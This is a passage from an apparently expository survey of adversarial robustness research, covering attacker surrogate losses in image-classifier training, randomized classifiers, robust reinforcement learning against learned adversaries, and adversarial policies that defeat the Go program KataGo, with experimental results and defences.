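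Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never smaller than the error. This suits the classifier, because lowering an upper limit on the error also limits the error. It does not suit the attacker, because an upper limit can rise while the error stays at zero. Suppose that there are three classes and the attacker can choose between two alterations of a picture:

| | True class | First rival | Second rival | Cross-entropy | Highest rival minus true class |
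|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.08 | −0.01 |
| Alteration B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks alteration A, and the network still gives the right answer, although alteration B would have caused an error. The problem grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, the true class can have the highest probability at just above 0.1, where the cross-entropy is about 2.3.

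Robey and colleagues also construct a linear classifier for which this happens. It has two inputs, and its scores for the three classes are −*x*₂, −*x*₁ and *x*₁. The original input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input a distance of 0.8. Maximising cross-entropy moves it to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still correct. A move of the same length to about (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class. The cross-entropy there is about 0.92, lower than the 0.97 at (0, −0.2).

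Their conclusion that the surrogate removes every guarantee of robustness is too strong. If the attacker finds the true maximum of the cross-entropy over the allowed set, and it is below 0.69, the true class has a probability above one half everywhere in the set, so no alteration can cause an error. Above 0.69, the loss no longer shows whether an error exists, and the attack may miss one. This limitation is serious on CIFAR-10, where the networks they trained fail on more than half of the pictures under multi-step attacks, and the leaderboard networks they tested fail on about a third.

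### Separate objectives for the attacker and the classifier

Their solution is to let the classifier keep cross-entropy and give the attacker a different quantity to maximise:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{*},\, y)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \delta^{*}\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;\max_{j\neq y}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]$$

Here *f*_θ(*x*)ⱼ is the network's score for class *j*. The attacker maximises a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, which is positive exactly when the network makes an error. In the three-class example, this attacker picks B. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem contains the solution of another, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

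The attack algorithm, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a separate PGD-like search for each wrong class to raise that class's score relative to the correct class's. It then keeps the altered picture where the wrong class scores highest relative to the correct one, and training updates the network on that picture using ordinary cross-entropy.

The proof assumes that the attacker finds the largest gap. In a deep network, gradient steps can stop at a lower peak, so BETA cannot certify that a picture is safe. BETA also takes more computation than PGD because it runs a separate search for each wrong class. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes per picture, so a ten-step attack needs about 90 forward and backward passes, while PGD needs ten. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, would need 999 searches per picture.

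Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, with each of several methods. For each method, they tested the best saved version, which they chose using held-out pictures, and the last. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training that use different losses. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and it is part of AutoAttack. Each cell gives the accuracy of the best version and then the last.

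| Training method | Clean | 40-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% / 83.21% | 45.91% / 39.45% | 44.36% / 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% / 81.42% | 47.76% / 42.92% | 43.34% / 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% / 77.20% | 48.41% / 41.55% | 45.00% / 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% / 85.30% | 45.22% / 45.00% | 44.32% / 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% / 81.72% | 49.20% / 48.70% | 45.27% / 45.25% |

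With ten steps each, the best BETA and PGD networks are almost equally robust under APGD, and the BETA network is 1.66 points more accurate on unaltered pictures. The 20-step BETA network has the highest robust accuracy in the table, but it beats MART by only 0.27 points under APGD, and its attack takes about 18 times as many gradient calculations. The comparison does not include PGD training with equal computation or a test of these networks with the full AutoAttack.

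BETA works better for testing networks that others have trained. On nine networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster. But a targeted version of APGD already in AutoAttack matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine with the same number of steps. Gowal and colleagues had also reported in 2019 that attacking each wrong class separately gives more accurate estimates. Robey and colleagues mainly contribute a proof of why such attacks work on any classifier, and a way to train with them.

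### Robust overfitting

BETA's clearest advantage in the table is in the last version of each network. Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020. Robust accuracy on test pictures jumps just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the training updates, and then falls as training continues. In Robey and colleagues' experiment, the PGD network dropped from 45.91% to 39.45% under a 40-step attack, while the ten-step BETA network dropped only from 45.22% to 45.00%.

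The size of BETA's advantage is uncertain. The last BETA network leads the last PGD network by 5.55 points under 40-step PGD but by only 1.5 points under APGD. APGD should be the stronger attack, yet the last PGD network was more accurate under APGD than under 40-step PGD. A developer can also avoid most of the decline by keeping the best saved version, and BETA then has no advantage in robustness.

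Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's surrogate loss. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, keep the minimax game and explain the overfitting differently. They argue that when the learning rate falls, the classifier gets better at memorising details of the attacked training pictures, and the attacker becomes too weak to counter it. The classifier then learns non-robust features that do not help it classify new pictures. Their method, ReBAT, restores the balance between the two players by restricting the classifier or strengthening the attack, and they report no robust overfitting even after very long training.

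If Wang and colleagues are right, separate objectives are not necessary to prevent robust overfitting. Their account could also explain BETA's result, since an attacker that runs nine searches per picture is stronger than one that runs a single search. Training one network with BETA and another with PGD, using equally strong attacks, would help separate the two explanations. Robey and colleagues gave both attackers the same number of steps per search, so their comparison cannot separate them.

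### Choosing a classifier at random

Even with a perfect attacker, a fixed classifier is at a disadvantage, like a player who shows a coin first, because the attacker can respond to it. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes that the defender keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each picture. Under this mixed strategy, the attacker knows the probabilities but not which classifier was picked.

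Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give a small example. Half of the data lies at 0 and belongs to class −1. The other half belongs to class +1 and is split evenly between the points −1 and +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier predicts class +1 only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of +½. Each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered data, and the attacker can make either one misclassify every point.

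Now suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose between them. The attacker can move a point from 0 to −1, which fools the first classifier, or to +1, which fools the second, but it cannot do both, so these points are misclassified half the time. The attacker can still move the points at −1 and +1 to 0, where both classifiers are wrong, so the total error is 3/4 instead of 1. If the attacker always moved points from 0 to the same side, the defender could respond by always using the classifier that is not fooled there. The attacker should therefore toss a coin too, and then neither player gains by changing strategy.

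The benefit of randomness depends on which classifiers are available. In this example, a classifier that always answers −1 would be wrong on exactly half of the data under any attack, which does better than the coin toss. Meunier and colleagues also note that some fixed classifier is optimal when the classes are far enough apart.

Pinot and colleagues give a more general argument, in which the attacker is penalized slightly for each point it moves or for how far it moves them. The attacker therefore moves only points close enough to the boundary to change the classifier's answer. Once it has moved the class +1 points out of a strip beside the boundary, only class −1 points remain there, so the classifier's best response is to relabel the strip as −1. That moves the boundary and makes a different attack optimal. They prove that this game has no equilibrium between a fixed classifier and a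 fixed attack, and that some mixture of two classifiers does better than any single one.

This result is compatible with the equilibrium in the linear game because the attackers differ. At Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium, the attacker keeps shifting inputs that the classifier ignores, since it faces no penalty for doing so. If each shift carried even a small penalty, the attacker would stop shifting those inputs, and the classifier would have a reason to use them again.

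The experiments are less convincing than the theory. Pinot and colleagues mixed two networks, choosing the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. They trained the first against PGD and the second, in the ordinary way, on attacks against the first. On CIFAR-10 they reported 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

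Those figures are inconsistent if the first network is as vulnerable inside the mixture as the one they tested alone. An attacker could target only the first network, which would then be right 42% of the time. Even if the second network never made a mistake, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100%, or 53.6%. The adapted attack would then have been weaker than this simple one, and the true gain may be much smaller than 13 points. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no certified accuracy.

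Meunier and colleagues updated every network in the mixture against attacks on the whole mixture. This improved on ordinary adversarial training by a little over one point, with no loss of clean accuracy. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four networks took twelve times as long. The researchers kept the better of two runs for each setting and warned that precise conclusions were difficult to draw. A mixture reduces only the average success of an attack. If an attacker can submit the same altered picture repeatedly, and the defender draws a new classifier each time, the picture will eventually reach a classifier that gets it wrong.

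### Effect on later classifiers

Changes to the game have so far barely improved the accuracy of image classifiers. The rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017 came mainly from more training data and different networks. Separate objectives made almost no difference to the best ten-step network's accuracy under APGD, and the more careful experiment with mixtures gained about one point but took several times the computation.

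Computing an equilibrium is also still difficult. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that some algorithms with theoretical guarantees must store every past strategy of both players, which is impractical for medium or large collections of pictures. In *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, Haldar and Song (2023) replace the attacker's search with a second network that learns to alter pictures and, once trained, can attack a new one without calculating a gradient. Their convergence result describes what happens to the loss as the training set grows, so it does not show whether the two networks stop cycling.

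Other papers besides Robey and colleagues' also give the two players separate objectives. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), the learner commits first, and if the adversary has several equally good replies, the learner prepares for the most damaging one. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses one reward for the language model that writes attacks and another for the language model that answers them.

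## Simulated robots trained against an opponent that disturbs them

Unlike an image classifier, whose answer has no effect on the next picture, a robot's controller acts many times a second, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Researchers often train such controllers with reinforcement learning. At each step, the controller receives the robot's state, a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and chooses an action, such as how hard to turn each joint. It then receives a reward, a number that might measure how far the robot moved forward. A neural network serves as the policy, the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the network to raise the return, which is the total reward over one attempt, or episode.

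Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot common in these experiments, has a state of 11 numbers and three joints to control. An opponent can push the robot into a position from which it will fall several steps later, instead of knocking it over in one step.

### Forces that stand in for errors in the simulator

Training on a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so researchers usually train a policy in a simulator and transfer it to the robot. The simulator's masses and friction never match the real ones exactly. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating these errors as extra forces. For example, a push of 12 newtons accelerates a 10-kilogram cart at 1.2 metres per second squared. If the cart actually weighs 12 kilograms, it accelerates at 1.0, the same as the lighter cart would if a force of 2 newtons opposed the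 push. A policy that works despite such forces should also work with a heavier cart.

Their method, known as RARL, trains a second network that applies forces to chosen parts of the robot. The two networks play a zero-sum game:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t, d_t)\Big]$$

Here π is the robot's policy and ν is the adversary's. The reward *r* at step *t* depends on the state *s*ₜ, the robot's action *a*ₜ and the adversary's force *d*ₜ, and the adversary receives −*r*. The algorithm improves the robot's policy for several updates with the adversary fixed, then improves the adversary with the robot's policy fixed, and repeats.

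The adversary learned pushes that random forces would rarely produce. One task was to balance a pole on a cart that moves along a track. When the cart stood still and the pole was tilting, the adversary increased the tilt. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further and risk running off the track.

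The other tasks used a swimmer with three links, Hopper, and two two-legged robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The baseline was the same kind of network trained without an adversary by TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting parameters. The best policies had these average returns when nothing disturbed the robot:

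| Task | Without adversary | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL's best policy gained 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d but lost about 1% on the swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on all four, so its benefit on the swimmer and Hopper came from fewer poor training runs.

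In the main test, Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's torso mass or the ground friction after training. The torso mass during training was 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2d, and they tested both lighter and heavier torsos. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, they also varied mass and friction together. RARL earned a higher return than the baseline for most combinations, and the baseline's return fell sharply when friction changed. The results appear only in graphs, without scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

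Pinto and colleagues did not compare their policies with ones trained on random forces. They argue that a robot could overfit to an adversary that never changes, but their only baseline was trained without disturbances. The results show that training with disturbances helps, but not how much of the gain required an opponent that learns.

### Attacks on the robot's actions

RARL needs a simulator in which the adversary can push on the robot. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the robot's own actions instead. In one version of their game, the adversary takes over completely with probability α at each step, which resembles a sudden shove. In the other, it mixes its action into every step, which resembles a constant force:

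$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$$

Suppose the robot chooses a torque of 0.8, the adversary chooses −1, and α is 0.1. With takeovers, the joint receives 0.8 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. With mixing, it receives 0.62 every time.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the takeover game always has a deterministic optimal policy, and that their algorithm converges to the equilibrium value when the states and actions fit in a table. The mixing game, however, may require a random policy. For example, let actions range from −1 to 1, let α be one half, and let the reward be the square of the executed action. If the robot always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1 and the reward is 0. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, the adversary's best choice is 0 and the reward is 1/4.

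In simulation, both games produced policies that withstood sudden disturbances and changes in mass. These policies also scored higher than ordinary ones when nothing disturbed them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary discourages policies that work only if every action is carried out exactly as intended. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which proposes a rival method, tested the takeover version and found that it lacked robustness.

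The disturbance can also come from another robot. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), a robot arm had to pick up a block while a second arm learned to interfere, sometimes by pushing the block off the table. The arm trained against this opponent succeeded about 50% of the time, and an arm with ordinary training about 30%. When the interfering arm moved at random, the two block-lifting arms did about equally well. In competitive games such as Go, the opponent is the other player, and in team games such as StarCraft, it may control a teammate.

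### Attacks on what the robot observes

An adversary can also falsify the robot's sensor readings while leaving its true state unchanged. Every number the policy receives may then be wrong by up to ε, much like the pixels in an attacked image. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, identify two separate weaknesses. The network may react too strongly to a tiny change in its input, as image classifiers do. The policy itself may also be fragile, even if the network computes it perfectly.

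A small grid with a goal and several traps illustrates how a policy can be fragile. The best policy reaches the goal easily if it receives its true position. An adversary that can shift the reported position by one square makes the same policy walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that also uses its earlier observations and actions can infer its true position, which almost cancels the effect of the attack in this grid.

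In 2020, the same researchers and others addressed the network's sensitivity with SA-PPO. SA-PPO adds a penalty to PPO, another standard training algorithm, when a small change in the observation could greatly change the robot's action. Their 2021 method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), addresses the policy.

When the robot's policy is fixed, attacking it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so ATLA uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker. The attacker observes the true state, changes the robot's readings, and receives the negative of the robot's reward. It needs to run the robot's policy many times, but doesn't need access to its network. ATLA alternates between updating the attacker once and updating the robot once against it. Because the robot no longer sees the true state, Zhang and colleagues also tried an LSTM, a network with memory.

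They trained 21 robots for each setting, attacked all of them in six ways and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell below gives that robot's return without an attack, then under the most damaging attack. Ant is a four-legged robot.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 5687 / −872 | 7117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5696 / −513 | 5609 / −886 |
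| SA-PPO | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 4292 / 2511 | 3632 / 3028 |
| ATLA with memory | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5612 / 716 | 5766 / 2485 |
| ATLA with memory and SA-PPO's penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 5359 / 3765 | 6157 / 4806 |

A negative return means the attack made the robot run backwards. Memory alone gives little protection, but adding the learned attacker raises the return under attack on every robot. Combining ATLA with the penalty gives the highest return under attack on all four, which supports the view that the network and the policy are separate weaknesses.

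The attacker's strength during training mattered. Zhang and colleagues also trained robots against an older attack that uses the network's estimate of future reward. When tested under the strongest attack, those robots scored 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2d, worse than robots that had never trained against an attack.

Training time may explain part of ATLA's advantage. The released settings train ATLA for about 5 million steps and PPO and SA-PPO for about 2 million, according to *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for robust reinforcement learning. Also, as with image classifiers, results under the attacks tried give only an upper limit on worst-case performance. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced another learned attacker and warned that ATLA's robots may adapt to the attacker they faced in training. Robots trained against the new attacker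 resisted it much better than ATLA's robots did, and resisted ATLA's attacker only slightly less well.

### Timid policies and unstable training

Training for the worst case can make a robot too cautious. Suppose running earns a reward of 10 if nobody pushes the robot and 0 if somebody does, while shuffling earns 4 and 3. If pushes occur in one episode out of a hundred, running averages 9.9 and shuffling 3.99. But training against an adversary that can always push favours shuffling, because its worst case is better. SA-PPO, which trains for the worst nearby observation, shows a similar loss on HalfCheetah, where its return without an attack is about half of PPO's. ATLA with the penalty loses only 13%, so worst-case training does not always reduce return this much.

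A strong adversary can also prevent learning. If every attempt fails whatever the robot does, the rewards don't distinguish better actions from worse ones. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that RARL's adversary can learn faster than the robot and become too aggressive. To use RARL in a car-racing task, Chen and colleagues needed to train the robot alone at first, update it two to five times as often as the adversary, and switch the forces off in a quarter to a half of cases.

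The most direct remedy is to limit the adversary. Tessler and colleagues' α sets such a limit, although *Taming the Adversary* describes this as better suited to errors in the robot's actions than to lasting changes in its dynamics. Other methods penalise the adversary for large disturbances. *LiRA* (2024) automatically adjusts the strength of the disturbance as the robot learns. In its real-world experiment, a walking robot trained for 160 episodes, or about 80 minutes. The disturbance stayed near the level of ordinary noise for the first half, while the robot learned the basics, and then grew. Under a large disturbance, the robot learned to relax its joints and walk in the direction of the push.

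An attacker that can choose any reading within ε at each step can make a sensor jump between extremes, which few real faults do. In *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023), Liang and colleagues also limit how much the disturbance can change from one step to the next. The attacker can still push the robot steadily in one direction or make a reading drift, and a robot trained only against rapid changes may have little practice with either.

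Another approach changes the order of play. A robot's designers choose its policy before it meets any disturbance, so the robot is the leader, or first mover, in a Stackelberg game. In 2022, Huang and colleagues modelled robust training this way and gave the adversary an objective that was not the exact opposite of the robot's. The adversary could then search for difficult but manageable conditions instead of making the robot fail every time.

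Training against several adversaries makes it harder for the robot to specialise in beating one. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark, adds that alternating updates can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, and that a population of adversaries helps prevent this. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of adversaries but updates only the few that currently do the most damage. Its policies withstood newly trained adversaries better than RARL's did. Updating the whole group worked poorly, even against the worst adversary in it, so having several adversaries was not enough by itself.

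### Comparison with randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation uses no opponent. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws values such as mass and friction at random from fixed ranges, and the robot has to cope with whatever it gets. If *P* is the set of possible physical settings and *J*(π, *p*) is the policy's expected return under setting *p*, randomisation maximises the average over *P*, while a game against an adversary that chooses the setting maximises the minimum:

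$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P}\big[J(\pi,p)\big] \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \max_{\pi}\;\min_{p\in P} J(\pi,p)$$

The game has not shown a general advantage over this simpler method. In simulation, which one does better depends on the kind of game and the kind of test. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports each method's worst score over a range of physical settings, averaged over ten training runs. In the game M2TD3, the adversary chooses the physical settings directly. Scores are comparable only within a row.

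| Robot and number of varied settings | RARL | Randomisation | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | −1.77 | 1.64 | 4.13 |
| Ant, 3 | −2.38 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | −0.70 | 2.12 | 2.61 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 | −0.81 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Hopper, 2 | 3.34 | 4.68 | 5.33 |

Randomisation beats RARL in every row, but RARL used an older learning algorithm, DDPG, while randomisation and M2TD3 both used its successor, TD3. Comparing those two is therefore fairer. M2TD3's adversarial training beats randomisation in four of the five rows, and the difference in the fifth is within the margin of error. However, the test favours M2TD3 because it measures worst-case performance, which M2TD3 trains for, while randomisation trains for the average.

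Chen and colleagues tested training methods on Hopper under more kinds of disturbance. Randomisation did best when the robot's dynamics changed or its actions arrived late. ATLA with SA-PPO's penalty did best when the adversary or random noise altered the observations or actions. This makes sense, since randomising masses gives a robot no practice with false readings. But the randomised robot was trained with a different learning algorithm and about a fifth as much experience as the ATLA robot, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from training against an opponent. When several disturbances occurred together, the ATLA robot's score fell to less than half its normal level.

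Further tests used a simulated humanoid and a robot arm. Every method used PPO and had the same main budget of simulated experience, which ATLA had to split between the robot and the adversary. The most consistent method was SPiDR, which has no opponent. It randomises the simulator and penalises the robot for entering situations where different versions of the physics lead to different outcomes. When the arm had to open a drawer, ordinary randomisation matched SPiDR's 99.6% success rate but exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

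Recent results on physical robots support randomisation but do not compare it with a learned opponent. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained without randomisation survived about as well in simulation as one trained with it. On the real bicycle, policies trained without it caused strong vibrations and immediate falls. The humanoid in *HumanX* (2026) trained with random physical properties and sustained random pushes, which the paper calls particularly important for reliable use on the real machine. The RARL experiments did not include random pushes of this kind as a control, which would require no second network.

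Randomisation also has drawbacks. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) argues that it sacrifices accuracy for robustness and often needs a great deal of computation. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) says that it tends to produce overly conservative policies when conditions vary widely. A single policy that must work for both a light and a heavy robot may move too carefully for either, so training without an opponent can still produce timid behaviour.

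## Go programs beaten by opponents trained to exploit them

Many of the strongest programs for competitive games learn by self-play, against copies of themselves, so they face a capable opponent in every training game. If that made them robust, only a better player could beat them. Researchers test this with adversarial policies, which follow the rules of the game but learn to defeat one particular opponent and may play badly against everyone else.

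### Wrestlers and footballers

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked players in simulated contests such as sumo wrestling, a penalty kick and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. An earlier project had trained these players in pairs, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one player, the victim, and used PPO to train a new opponent against it, much as ATLA trains its attacker.

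The new opponents won by behaving oddly. The goalkeeper did not stand up. The blocker moved strangely on the ground and never touched the runner, which still failed to get past. The runner's network receives the blocker's posture as part of its input, so a posture that never occurred in self-play can make the runner move badly, much as altered pixels can make an image classifier mislabel an image.

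These players were well below human level, so they might have failed just because they were weak. Go programs allow a harder test because the strongest ones play better than any human.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses it to explore how the game might continue. The search budget is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

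The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters. They trained an adversary, a much smaller network that started from random values, by having it play against a frozen KataGo and learn only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began against an early, weak version of KataGo because it would have lost every game to a stronger one. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one with a larger search budget.

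The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much training computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

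They repeated the attack against the corrected program and got a more serious result. The second adversary, which examined 600 positions per move, also beat KataGo without the correction:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than any human, and at 10 million it needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search therefore helps, but it is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), which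 lowers the share to 10%.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group first, which an amateur would see. But it typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the last move.

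People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used the method against several other Go programs. Without retraining, the adversary itself won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

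### Average strength and worst-case strength

The adversary loses to amateurs, amateurs lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the adversary. A single rating cannot describe three players who beat one another in a circle. Ratings measure results against typical opponents, while robustness depends on the worst one. Game theorists measure the second with exploitability:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\nu} W(\nu,\pi) \;-\; W^{*}$$

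Here *W*(ν, π) is the share of games an opponent ν wins against the program π, and *W*\* is the share it would win if both sides played perfectly. If the players take each colour equally often, *W*\* is 50%, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 97 − 50 = 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

Self-play can leave such a gap in a program's skill because it trains the program on the positions that its own games reach. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that arises in one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting the mistake would change the result of at most one game in 100,000, so training puts almost no pressure on the program to correct it. An exploiter that can steer most games into such a position wins most games. Both copies in self-play also make the same misjudgement, so if they treat a ring of stones as safe, neither tries to capture it.

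In theory, some idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but programs such as KataGo only approximate those forms. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play should already have exposed weaknesses that are easy to find. The attack on KataGo shows that self-play can still leave serious ones.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions taken from the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

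Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences, training new attackers against each defended program. The table gives the attackers' win rates and their total training computation as a share of the defended program's. If an attacker was trained from an older one, the total includes the computation used to train the older one.

| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
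|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
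| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker A | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker A | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker B | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker B | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

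The attackers used 600 visits in all of these games, slightly more than a defender with 512. Even without search, the gift attacker and attackers A and B won 13% to 29% of games against defenders with 512 visits, so their wins did not depend on having more visits.

**Training on the known attack.** By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year and never lost to the original adversary. However, a retrained ring attack won 65% of games against it, and a new "gift" attack won 91%. The gift attack exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, as if it could capture one back, when a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen to 0% and the retrained ring attack's to 3%.

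This version then lost most of its games to another ring attack. The new attacker started from an older one and took 293 more GPU-days to train, about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo. Attackers can therefore adapt an existing attack with little compute.

Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. Unlike in matching pennies, training did not cycle. With at least 16 visits, each new defender usually beat all earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. Each new attacker also beat the earlier defenders.

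The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker could still beat it. Attacker A provides the fairest test, because it started from an early, weak adversary and never saw the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, where KataGo is still superhuman. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, compared with 97% for the original adversary against the undefended program, so the defence did help when combined with more search. But this is weak evidence that the defender is safe at 4,096 visits, because attackers are hard to train reliably. The original adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly improved. The attacker from the last round won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

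The defence made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final defender lost 66% of games to the KataGo network it had started from, although it remained far above human level. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 5,114 GPU-days and the defenders used 282. The compute needed to find attacks limits how many a developer can train against.

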